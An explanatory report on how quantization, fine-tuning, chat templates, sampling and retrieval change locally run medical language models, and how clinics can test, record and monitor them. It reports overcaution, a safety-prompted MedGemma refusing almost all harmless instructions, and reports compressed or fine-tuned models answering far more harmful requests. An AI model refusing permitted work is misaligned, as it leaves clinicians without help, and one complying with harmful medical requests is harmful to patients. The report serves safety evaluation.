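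Rounding slightly shifts the probability of every possible next token rather than deleting particular facts from the model. This rarely matters when one token is much more likely than the rest, but it can reverse an answer when "safe" and "unsafe" are almost equally likely.

On five general tests, none of them medical, Kurt's 16-bit model averaged 69.5%, the Q4_K_M copy 69.2% and the smallest 3-bit copy 65.5%. The 3-bit copy's score fell most on mathematical word problems, from 77.6% to 68.3%.

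### A clinical test at three precisions

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, September 2026) examines how compression affects medical answers from two general models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and three medical ones, BioMistral, Meditron and Med42. All five have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested each at 16 bits and made 8-bit and 4-bit copies with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

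The researchers used five benchmarks. The MedQA test had 1,273 licensing questions, and the MedMCQA sample had 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Med-HALT tests whether a model can recognise false medical statements. For HealthBench, three of the models wrote replies in 150 health conversations. MedSafetyBench has 450 harmful medical requests that a model should refuse. The table gives percentage scores on the other four benchmarks at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

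| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Med-HALT | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 / 53.3 / 53.1 | 17.8 / 17.6 / 15.8 | 52.9 / 53.0 / 52.0 | 49.4 / 47.7 / 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 / 59.6 / 58.9 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 29.2 | 61.3 / 61.3 / 61.3 | 23.6 / 23.0 / 22.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 41.0 / 41.3 / 41.3 | 21.3 / 20.9 / 17.1 | 51.5 / 51.1 / 51.8 | Not tested |
| Meditron 7B | 27.7 / 27.7 / 27.7 | 59.0 / 58.7 / 59.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | Not tested |
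| Med42 8B | 61.0 / 61.2 / 56.9 | 27.2 / 27.9 / 26.0 | 65.9 / 65.8 / 63.4 | 30.0 / 30.3 / 32.8 |

The models differed far more in how often they refused harmful requests. At 16 bits, the refusal rate ranged from 10.2% for Meditron to 74.9% for the most cautious model. At 4 bits, Qwen's rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% and Meditron's from 10.2% to 7.3%.

Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that 8-bit GPTQ is a safe default, but that a 4-bit copy needs testing for each model and task. They emphasise that, at 4 bits, BioMistral lost 19.7% of its 16-bit score on MedMCQA, Llama lost 23.0% on HealthBench, and Qwen lost 26.8% on HealthBench's emergency cases.

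### How far the clinical results can be trusted

The MedMCQA loss is the least convincing. Each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Llama and BioMistral scored well below that even before compression, which is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 questions. The prompt, or the program that read the answers, probably introduced a systematic error, so BioMistral's fall from 21.3% to 17.1% is poor evidence that it lost medical knowledge.

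The researchers tried to repair the 4-bit models by repeating the compression with 128 MedQA questions as the sample text, and the results strengthen this suspicion. Med42's MedMCQA score rose to 56.1%, about twice its 16-bit score, while its MedQA score fell to 26.6%. The sample text only guides the rounding, so it can hardly have added that much medical knowledge. It more likely changed how the model laid out its answers.

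Some of the apparent robustness is also misleading. Meditron scored exactly 50.0% on Med-HALT at every precision, but the test has two possible answers, so random guessing would also score about 50%. Lower precision would not be expected to reduce a score that is already at chance.

Qwen's score on the 19 emergency cases fell 26.8%, from 0.289 to 0.212, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 16-bit score alone runs from 0.09 to 0.49. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with a large loss on HealthBench overall but a loss of only 2.6% on the emergency cases. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe the emergency result as preliminary.

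Another problem with the HealthBench scores is that each model graded its own replies against physician-written criteria, so compression changed the grader as well as the replies. The researchers attributed Med42's apparent 9.3% improvement at 4 bits to this self-grading, which may also have distorted Llama's 23.0% loss.

A program counted refusals on MedSafetyBench by searching for keywords. It can count a harmful answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, or miss a refusal that is worded unusually. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared this kind of count with an AI judge's verdicts. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points.

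Three of the study's findings remain credible. Compression to 8 bits changed scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and Med-HALT by less than one percentage point. The effect of compression to 4 bits varied by model. On MedQA, Med42 lost 4.1 points and the others lost less than one. Changes in accuracy also didn't predict changes in refusals. Qwen lost only 0.7 points on MedQA but refused about 30 fewer of the 450 harmful requests. Counting refusals by keyword makes that last comparison less reliable, but Kadadekar found the same mismatch using an AI judge.

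### Why "4-bit" is not specific enough

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters each. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which a clinic would have approved if it had checked only the quality of ordinary answers.

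Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method. By the AI judge's scoring, refusal rates in the Q4_K_M copies changed by no more than 2.7 points. Q4_K_M is a GGUF format, the file type that llama.cpp and Ollama use. Twagirayezu and Mitra's GPTQ results may therefore overstate the loss of refusals for a clinic that uses Ollama. Kadadekar still advises against treating Q4_K_M as safe for every model, because one of the six copies failed the study's checks.

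Earlier research that Twagirayezu and Mitra cite also shows that the number of bits alone does not reliably predict how well a compressed model performs. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and found that compression usually made little difference on medical tasks. However, Llama 3.3 70B's MedQA score fell from 73.2% to 55.5% at 8 bits but only to 70.5% at 4 bits. The larger drop occurred with an 8-bit method other than GPTQ, so 8-bit compression is not safe with every method.

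*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that the safest 4-bit quantization method depends on the model. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,067 difficult safety questions. With QUIK, Llama's share of safe answers stayed at about 93%, but Mistral's fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. With AWQ, Llama's share fell more than Mistral's.

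Safety losses can also be larger in languages other than English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that nearly all the methods tested made answers to non-English prompts less safe, especially in Korean.

Two files with the same model name and format can differ if different repackagers made them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested downloaded, compressed copies of 27 models by asking them to define 429 rare English words. Compression to the Q4_K_M format did no clear damage in models with at least a billion parameters. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters typically lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions.

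The damaged models still produced fluent text. One model defined "dirge" correctly at 16 bits, but its most compressed copy said the word was not English and then wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Compression might cause similar errors with rare drug names, although the study did not test them.

Three of the 27 models became unusable at the strongest compression. Copies of the same model from Ollama and the repackager Unsloth gave different results. Singh and colleagues conclude that users need to check each file. Ollama's default download for several popular models is a 4-bit copy, but they know of no standard model card that lists scores for compressed copies beside the original's.

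*MedPsy* (2026) reports tests of two small medical models in six GGUF formats. The developers chose Q4_K_M and advised against using the 1.7-billion-parameter model below 4 bits for medicine. With both files at about 2 GB, the 4-billion-parameter model at 3 bits did better than the smaller one at 8 bits, so a clinic short of memory may get better results from a larger model that is more heavily compressed.

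### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals more than compression does. In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original Llama 2 7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ten ordinary, harmless conversations using QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a compressed model. After that, it complied with 42.3% of harmful requests at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. Since the two rates are almost equal, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be less affected.

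Fine-tuning can also worsen performance on the task it was meant to improve. Twagirayezu and Mitra also tried to repair their 4-bit models by training them on 1,000 MedQA questions. Most then did worse on MedQA, with Med42's score falling from 56.9% to 45.2%.

### Templates, instructions and sampling

A chat template uses special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's question and the model's answer. The template may come inside the GGUF file, or the runtime may supply its own. If a repackager gets the template wrong, the model receives text in a layout that was rare in its training data.

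Even a correct template can change a test score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered accuracy for all six models tested. This doesn't justify a clinic removing the template, because developers train chat models with it, but scores with and without it are not comparable. *As a Language Model* (2026) cites research in which the template also changed how much models relied on the documents they received.

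The chat template also affects safety during further training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained models on harmless examples and varied the share that used the template. As that share rose, the models became more likely to answer harmful requests.

The system prompt can have equally large effects. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot test, adding a few safety reminders to the prompt made the smaller MedGemma refuse almost every harmless instruction.

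Context length is the number of tokens a model can use at once, including the question, any documents and the answer. Runtimes often set it below the model's maximum to save memory. If a patient's record is too long, the software may drop part of it without a clear warning. A summary could then omit a drug allergy because the model never received the page that mentioned it.

The most important sampling setting is temperature, T. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the runtime converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token, and at zero the runtime always picks it. Researchers often test at zero because the results are easier to repeat.

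If a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, a test at temperature 0 would show a refusal every time, but a user running it at temperature 1 would get a different opening about once in 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues found that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. They varied the sampling settings when they tested the AWQ copies, so the difference combines the effects of compression and sampling.

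### What retrieved documents change

A clinic that connects its model to guidelines or patient records often uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches these documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how the added passages affect safety. Using their SaFE-Scale method, they asked 34 locally run models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions.

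A high-risk error is choosing a wrong option that a radiologist had marked as one that could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. Dangerous overconfidence means giving a risky wrong answer consistently when asked the same question several times. The table shows averages across the models.

| Text supplied with the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
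| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence was a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the correct answer. No clinic has such a note for a new patient, so these results show the most that good documents could achieve. The conflicting version added one distracting sentence. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, from roughly five questions in 200 to seven.

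Real searches helped much less. Passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, modestly reduced high-risk errors. The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors. The multi-step search increased dangerous overconfidence in 18 of the 34 models and reduced it in 14, compared with using no documents. Filling the context barely improved accuracy and increased the average answer time from 18 to 27 seconds.

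Without documents, the models repeated their high-risk errors (average consistency score 87.8 out of 100) almost as consistently as their correct answers (94.9). Asking a model the same question five times is therefore a weaker safeguard than Zhang and colleagues' results with simulated patients might suggest.

Wind and colleagues also found that the deployment condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and 38% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence, compared with 8% and 17% for the model's family. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because two of the six conditions gave models notes written to support the right answer. The choice of model may also matter more than these figures imply, because "family" means a brand such as Qwen or Llama, and its share excludes differences between large and small models of the same family.

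The labels are also uncertain, since a second, less experienced radiologist who labelled the options independently agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The order of the conditions is probably more reliable than the exact rates, but it may not hold for written reports or questions about medicines.

A clinic therefore needs to test its document collection as part of the system. Adding an outdated guideline could make the answers worse even though the model file has not changed.

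### How to record what is running

A model's name is too vague to identify a tested system. "Llama 3.1 8B" could refer to any of the 13 compressed files Kurt made, whose average scores ranged from 65.5% to 69.9%. Kurt recorded the exact version of llama.cpp, the chat template and the compression format so that another researcher could repeat the work, and a clinic can keep a similar record on one page.

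| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Source | The download page, the publisher, the version and the date |
| File | The full file name and its hash |
| Format | The file type and compression, such as GGUF Q4_K_M, and who made the copy |
| Fine-tuning | The original model and any later training |
| Runtime | The program and its version number |
| Template and system prompt | The complete text of both |
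| Settings | Context length, temperature, other sampling settings and maximum answer length |
| Retrieved documents | The collection, its date and the search software's version |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, which changes if even one weight changes. The command to calculate it is `Get-FileHash` in PowerShell on Windows and `shasum -a 256` on a Mac, each followed by the file name. If the result matches the hash on the publisher's download page, the clinic has the same file as the publisher. A match does not show that the file is safe, and it does not cover settings stored elsewhere.

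Ollama users need to take particular care because a publisher can later attach the same model name to a different file. The command `ollama show --modelfile <model-name>` prints the template and any system prompt or settings saved with the model. An app that connects to Ollama can override those settings, so the clinic should record the app's settings as well.

The clinic can use the record to see when something has changed and the system needs retesting. If a doctor finds a wrong answer about warfarin, a colleague can also use the record to set up the same file, instructions and documents and ask the question again. At a temperature above zero, the colleague may have to ask several times before the error reappears, unless the clinic also saved the random seed, the number that starts the runtime's random choices.

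## How a clinic or individual can test a model before relying on it

Once a practice has recorded the exact file, settings and documents it uses, it can test that system on its own work. A few dozen cases may be enough to show that a model is unfit for a task, but showing that serious errors are rare takes many more. A practice needs about 300 answers without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%.

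The case for local testing rests partly on experience with older software. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records. In an outside test, the model performed far worse than advertised, giving a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63% of the time. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

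### Permitted tasks and hazards

A clinic should begin by writing down what staff may use the model for. "Help with clinical work" is too broad to test, but "summarise hospital discharge letters for a doctor who has the letter open" specifies the input, the user and how the output will be checked. The clinic should also list tasks staff might be tempted to try, such as working out a child's dose, and rule them out until someone has tested the model on them.

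The next step is to list what could go wrong in each permitted task. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a standard for this, DCB0160, for organisations that use health software. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explains that every organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment, even for a product that others have already assessed. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessment.

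The assessment produces a safety case and a hazard log, which rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, for example, rates likelihood from very low to very high and severity from minor to catastrophic. Severity depends partly on how many patients are harmed, so one death counts as major and several as catastrophic. This matters for a language model because a single fault can affect every patient whose records the model summarises.

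The two ratings combine into a risk level from 1 to 5. Level 1 needs no further action, level 4 requires the organisation to remove the hazard or add a control, and level 5 is unacceptable. If a practice uses a model to summarise letters and answer doctors' questions about medicines, its log might begin like this, with likelihoods that are guesses until the practice has test results.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Control | Test cases |
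|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary leaves out warfarin or a drug allergy | Major | Medium | Doctor prescribes from the medicines list in the record, never from the summary | Letters that mention the drug or allergy once, near the end |
| Answer gives milligrams for micrograms | Major | Low | Doctor takes every dose from the official drug reference | Questions about drugs with very small doses |
| Summary adds a diagnosis that is not in the letter | Considerable | Medium | Doctor checks new diagnoses against the letter | Letters that mention a suspected illness and then rule it out |
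| Runtime drops part of a long record | Major | Medium | Staff split records above a set length | Records just below and just above the limit |

The likelihood categories are too loose to serve as a passing standard. "Low" means that something could occur but won't in the great majority of cases. A model that left the allergy out of one letter in 20 would arguably qualify. The practice should assign a number to each category.

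The safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a small practice, two pages may be enough. They should state the permitted task, the test results, the remaining hazards and the controls staff must follow, and name the person who can switch the system off.

### The current status of DCB0160

DCB0160 is still in force but under review, and its current version, 3.2, dates from 2018. The official listing, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), marked it as active in July 2026 and gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a public consultation. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. Focus groups for the review asked for stronger monitoring after installation and found no existing standard that could replace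 the two.

The gap barely affects the hazard log, which works for any software. The standard gives less help with testing a system that can give two different answers to the same question. A practice that buys a finished product can ask the manufacturer for its DCB0129 documents, but if it downloads a general open-weight model, probably nobody has written any. Its own log then has to cover faults in the model as well as mistakes in how staff use it.

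Many NHS organisations do not complete this work even for products they buy. Oskrochi sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the software installations with usable data, 70.1% had no documented assurance under either standard, and only 17.3% had both. A product without this paperwork may still be safe, and someone may have tested it. But the organisations had an average of only about one full-time clinical safety officer each, and many officers had other duties, according to a follow-up analysis that BMJ Group reported in August 2026.

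Neither study covered general practice, so nobody knows how often family doctors follow the standard. England's care regulator, the CQC, tells practices in *GP mythbuster 109* that DCB0160 applies when they adopt eligible technology. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) object in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that practices are expected to evaluate and monitor AI systems without expert support. SSLMCs, which represents English family doctors, considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer and suggests that regional health boards pay to train one doctor to serve many practices. The more advanced training costs £475, and places are limited.

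### Writing the test cases

The practice's recent work is the best source of test cases. Staff can collect the questions and letters from an ordinary month, change the identifying details and keep the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and awkward layouts. If patients will use the system, some of them should write questions too, because a doctor's idea of how patients describe chest pain may be wrong.

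An ordinary month contains few emergencies, so a purely representative sample of cases would barely test the most important hazards. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest that hospitals can use test sets with extra cases of particular kinds and have experts decide the correct answers. A practice might write 200 routine cases and 100 based on the hazard log.

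Some test cases should omit essential information, so that the right response is to ask for it. Bielick and colleagues cite research in which leading models answered correctly even after researchers removed essential parts of the question, but failed when the wording changed slightly. Such models may be relying on familiar patterns in test questions. A practice can check for this by removing the patient's kidney function from a dosing question and seeing whether the model still gives a dose.

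Staff can test for bias by copying a case, changing only the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or insurance, and comparing the model's answers. Some differences will be medically correct, since pregnancy and age both affect prescribing, so a clinician has to decide whether each difference has a medical reason.

Before anyone sees the model's reply to a test case, a clinician writes down what an acceptable answer must and must not contain. For example, if a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the answer must warn of bleeding and advise speaking to a doctor or pharmacist first, and it must not call the combination safe. Without these notes, a grader can easily overlook a missing warning because the reply is fluent.

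### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases like those in the test. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call p the 95% upper limit. It is about 1% after 300 cases with no failures. After 19, the number of emergency conversations in Twagirayezu and Mitra's compression study, it is about 15%, so a model that fails one emergency in seven could still handle all 19 correctly.

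The table gives exact upper limits, including for tests with one or two failures.

| Cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% | 23% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These figures hold only if the cases are reasonably independent. Twenty rewordings of the warfarin question are useful for finding weak spots, but they give almost no evidence about how the model handles other medicines. A question asked three times counts as one case. The practice should still repeat the dangerous questions, because the answers can vary, and count a case as failed if any answer fails.

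The overall score on a test enriched with hazard cases also differs from the failure rate in daily use. Suppose the model fails 4 of the 200 routine cases (2%) and 8 of the 100 hazard cases (8%), for an overall failure rate of 4%. If only one real request in 20 resembles a hazard case, the expected failure rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8%, or 2.3%. The practice should report the two groups separately, because the 8% is the more important finding. Each group also needs its own upper limit. Even if the model does well on the routine cases, 100 hazard cases with no failures support only the claim that its failure rate on hazard cases is below 3%.

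A 300-case test takes 50 hours if each case takes four minutes to write and two clinicians each spend three minutes grading it. A practice that can't spare the time would do better to allow the model to do only one task and test it with 100 cases than to spread those cases across six tasks. Even a model that meets a 3% limit could produce up to 60 faulty summaries a year in a practice that produces 2,000.

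### Passing standards and blind grading

The practice should set the passing standard and the number of cases before testing. Otherwise, a doctor who already likes the tool may decide afterwards that two missed allergies are acceptable. One possible standard is no dangerous failures in the 100 hazard cases and at most four lesser failures in the 200 routine ones.

A rule of no failures in 100 cases separates very bad models from very good ones, but it is unreliable in between. A model that fails 5% of hazard cases has a 0.6% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.1% has a 90% chance. A model that fails 1% has about a 37% chance, which rises to about 75% if the practice allows three attempts with new cases each time. A failed test should therefore lead to a narrower task, a different model or a real repair, because retesting the same model until it passes is likely to let a poor one through.

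Fixing failures creates a similar problem. If staff rewrite the system prompt until the model passes the cases it failed, they have fitted the prompt to those cases. A sensible precaution is to keep a third of the cases hidden from whoever adjusts the system and to use them only for the final test.

At least two clinicians should grade the answers separately, without knowing which model or version wrote them. A receptionist can remove the labels and shuffle the order. When the practice compares a model with its own doctors, blinding may fail, as it did in the Mainz study. It works better between two versions of a model, because their styles are similar.

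Disagreements between graders are worth recording, because a single doctor's verdict is a weak standard. Wind and colleagues' study showed this when its radiologists gave conflicting labels. Someone who works alone could exchange cases with a neighbouring practice.

### Comparing two versions

The practice should test again after any change to the items in the configuration record, including a new runtime version or an updated guideline. It should run the old and new systems on the same cases and look at the answers that changed. In this invented example, the practice has replaced an 8-bit copy of its model with a 4-bit copy.

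| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 270 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 14 |

The old version got 282 of 300 cases right (94%) and the new one 274 (91%). Both versions did equally well or badly on 284 cases, so those cases do not help to decide which is better. Of the other 16, the new version did worse on 12 and better on 4. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 16 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The result suggests that the new version is worse but does not prove it.

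If five or fewer answers changed, the result cannot reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even if all of them got worse. But a clinic does not need statistical significance to reject the new version. Someone should read all 12 answers that got worse, and if one of them leaves out a drug allergy, that is reason enough to keep the old version. A new version can also be more dangerous than the old one and get the same score, for example if it corrects nine spelling mistakes but introduces nine dosing errors.

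Some answers will change between runs even if nothing in the system has changed, so the practice should run the test twice on the old version before comparing it with the new one. If 10 answers switch between right and wrong across those two runs, 16 switches after an update are not remarkable.

An unchanged system needs retesting too, though less often. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four prediction models for two and a half years across 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, because the patients had changed. Language models work differently, but their answers will also go out of date as new drugs and guidelines appear. A yearly test with some new cases seems a reasonable minimum.

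### When another model does the grading

A practice can save many hours by having a second model grade the answers. Most large studies of medical safety do this because they produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for doctors to read. The grading model is most dependable when it checks replies against a clinician's written list of requirements. If it has to judge whether advice is safe without such a list, it may make the same mistakes as the tested model, particularly if both come from the same model family. It also won't recognize the practice's own abbreviations.

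The grading method matters too, as Kadadekar's conflicting counts of refusals showed. Similarly, Awais and Rehman write that hospitals may use software that reads radiology reports to monitor imaging AI, but should not treat that software as an infallible standard.

Clinicians can correct for a grading model's errors by grading a sample that includes replies it marked as safe. Suppose the model marks 40 of 1,000 replies as unsafe. A doctor reads all 40 and a random 100 of the other 960. She agrees that 30 of the 40 are unsafe and finds 2 unsafe replies among the 100. The estimated total is then 30 + 960 × 0.02, or about 49 unsafe replies, compared with the 40 the model marked.

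Overall agreement would be misleading here, because the grading model and the doctor would agree on about 97% of the replies even though the model missed roughly 19 of the 49 unsafe ones. The estimate of 19 is also uncertain, since two failures in 100 are compatible with a rate of 6.2%, or about 60 missed replies. Even if the doctor had found no failures, the upper limit would be 3%, so there could still be as many as 29 missed replies. A small practice with 300 test answers gains little from this arrangement, because checking the grader properly takes much of the time it was supposed to save.

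Using a hosted model to grade the answers would also send the practice's text to a company's servers. That may be acceptable for invented cases, but not for real records that the practice installed a local model to protect.

### How many hospitals test on their own data

The best figures on local testing come from American hospitals and concern predictive models, which produce scores such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. According to MedTech Dive's report on a study of a 2023 survey, 1,696 hospitals, about 65% of respondents, used such models, and 61% of these had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Bielick and colleagues report that 44% had tested for bias in the same way, and that testing was more common at well-resourced health systems than at rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

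According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models. Staff who can build a model can usually test one, but someone who downloads a finished model may have no colleagues with those skills.

Newer figures are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the next year's survey and separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

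| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested for | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |

The 61% and 44% given earlier closely match the 2023 figures for "all or most", so the comparable figures for 2024 are 71% and 57%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports somewhat lower rates from the same 2024 survey, 66% and 53%, using a wider definition of a user. Small, rural and independent hospitals still tested less often.

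The survey covered whether hospitals tested but not how well, so a hospital that looked at 20 patients and one that looked at 20,000 could both answer yes. Chang and colleagues found that another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy.

None of these percentages applies to small practices that use language models. Language models are harder to test than predictive models. A hospital can compare a predicted readmission with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to read a language model's summary to find out whether it is right. Small practices also have fewer people to do the testing, so their testing rate is probably lower, though no survey appears to have measured it.

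Everson and colleagues reported that about a third of hospitals using predictive models did not consistently test them for accuracy or bias, or monitor results after installation. Of these hospitals, 28% already had a language model in their patient records, so they had adopted newer tools despite weak testing of older ones.

There is little research on smaller providers. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found 26 studies published since 2010, none of which described training, testing or using generative AI in a rural setting. Half of the studies mentioned a shortage of data or analysts. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) found that hospitals differ widely in their capacity to oversee AI, but it excluded providers that treat only outpatients.

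Some doctors in Britain use AI without involving their practice, which can't test tools it doesn't know about. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* describes a survey of 2,108 general practitioners, of whom 28% used AI tools in their clinical work and 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves.

### Sharing the work

Among professional societies, those in radiology have done the most to support testing. Awais and Rehman describe three programmes of the American College of Radiology. AI-LAB lets hospitals evaluate models on their own images, Assess-AI collects results from models in use, and ARCH-AI sets quality requirements for departments. A hospital with no data scientists can use services like these. They cover imaging, so a family practice can't use them to test summaries of letters, but a society of family doctors could set up similar programmes.

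Regional networks look more promising for small practices. If ten practices each grade 30 cases and find no failures, their 300 combined cases put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, compared with about 9.5% for each practice alone. Bielick and colleagues suggest this kind of pooling for conditions too rare for one institution to test.

Pooling works only if all ten practices run the same file with the same settings, which they can confirm by comparing hashes and configuration records. It can also hide a fault that affects only one practice. If the model fails 10% of the time at one practice, because that practice uses unusual abbreviations, and never at the other nine, the pooled rate is only 1%. Each practice should look at its own failures as well as the total.

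Public test sets are free and allow comparison with published results. But developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated with MedGemma. A poor score is a good reason to reject a model. Because a high score is weaker evidence, a practice should then test the model on cases that have never been online.

Independent evaluators could keep their test cases private and have the resources to use thousands of them. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. This is the closest thing many American providers have to independent evaluation. It certifies an organisation's procedures in areas such as governance, data management and safety monitoring, so a practice that passed would still need evidence about its own model.

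Bielick and colleagues argue that vendors should supply ready-made tools for local testing, and that if a community hospital can't afford to test a system, people should question whether the hospital should use it at all. Their argument is harder to apply to a free download, because there is no vendor bound by a sales contract. A rural clinic that gives up a useful tool may also have nothing better to replace it. A fair way to divide the work would be for a shared centre to test the common compressed copies of a few popular models on thousands of cases, and for each practice to add about 50 cases of its own.

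### What a person at home can test

A private user can follow a reduced version of the same procedure. The most useful step is to choose tasks where mistakes are easy to spot or do little harm, such as explaining the terms in a hospital letter or preparing questions for an appointment, rather than deciding whether to stop a medicine.

The user can then write about 20 questions with answers they can check against a medicine's leaflet or an official health website. Leaflets are particularly useful for finding omissions, because the user can check whether the model mentioned each serious warning. Several questions should describe emergencies, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, to see whether the model advises calling an ambulance. It makes sense to ask each question three times, and to repeat a few at the end of a long conversation, when models tend to be less safe. A pharmacist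 may be willing to look over two or three answers about the user's own medicines.

If a model fails one question in ten, a 20-question test has an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure, and one dangerous answer is enough reason to stop using the model for that purpose. A clean result is much less informative, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 checked answers with no failures, which few people will attempt.

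A home user can't test everything by asking the model more questions. Someone without medical training can check whether an answer matches a leaflet, but not whether the leaflet covers everything that matters for a patient with kidney disease and six prescriptions, because they won't notice that a risk is missing if they have never heard of it. They also can't test how the model would respond to them in a real crisis, since a calm person typing an invented message about suicide will probably write differently from someone in danger. In both cases, they have to rely on tests by clinicians, preferably of the same compressed file.

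## Filtering, monitoring and security after installation

A model that passes a clinic's tests will still give some bad answers in daily use. The clinic can use mostly free software to replace part of what a hosted service provides, including filters, monitoring and incident handling. Free guard models block most openly dangerous requests, but in a November 2026 test they were no better than chance at spotting harmful drug combinations. Finding ordinary medical errors still depends on people reading the answers.

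### How a guard model checks a message

A guard model returns a verdict instead of an answer, so the clinic needs a small program that sends each question to the guard, passes approved questions to the main model, and has the guard check the answer before anyone sees it.

Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard learned a fixed set of forbidden topics during training. *TRACE* (2026) shows that neither explains its verdicts or accepts new categories from the user, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model applies a written policy to a message and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A clinic can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

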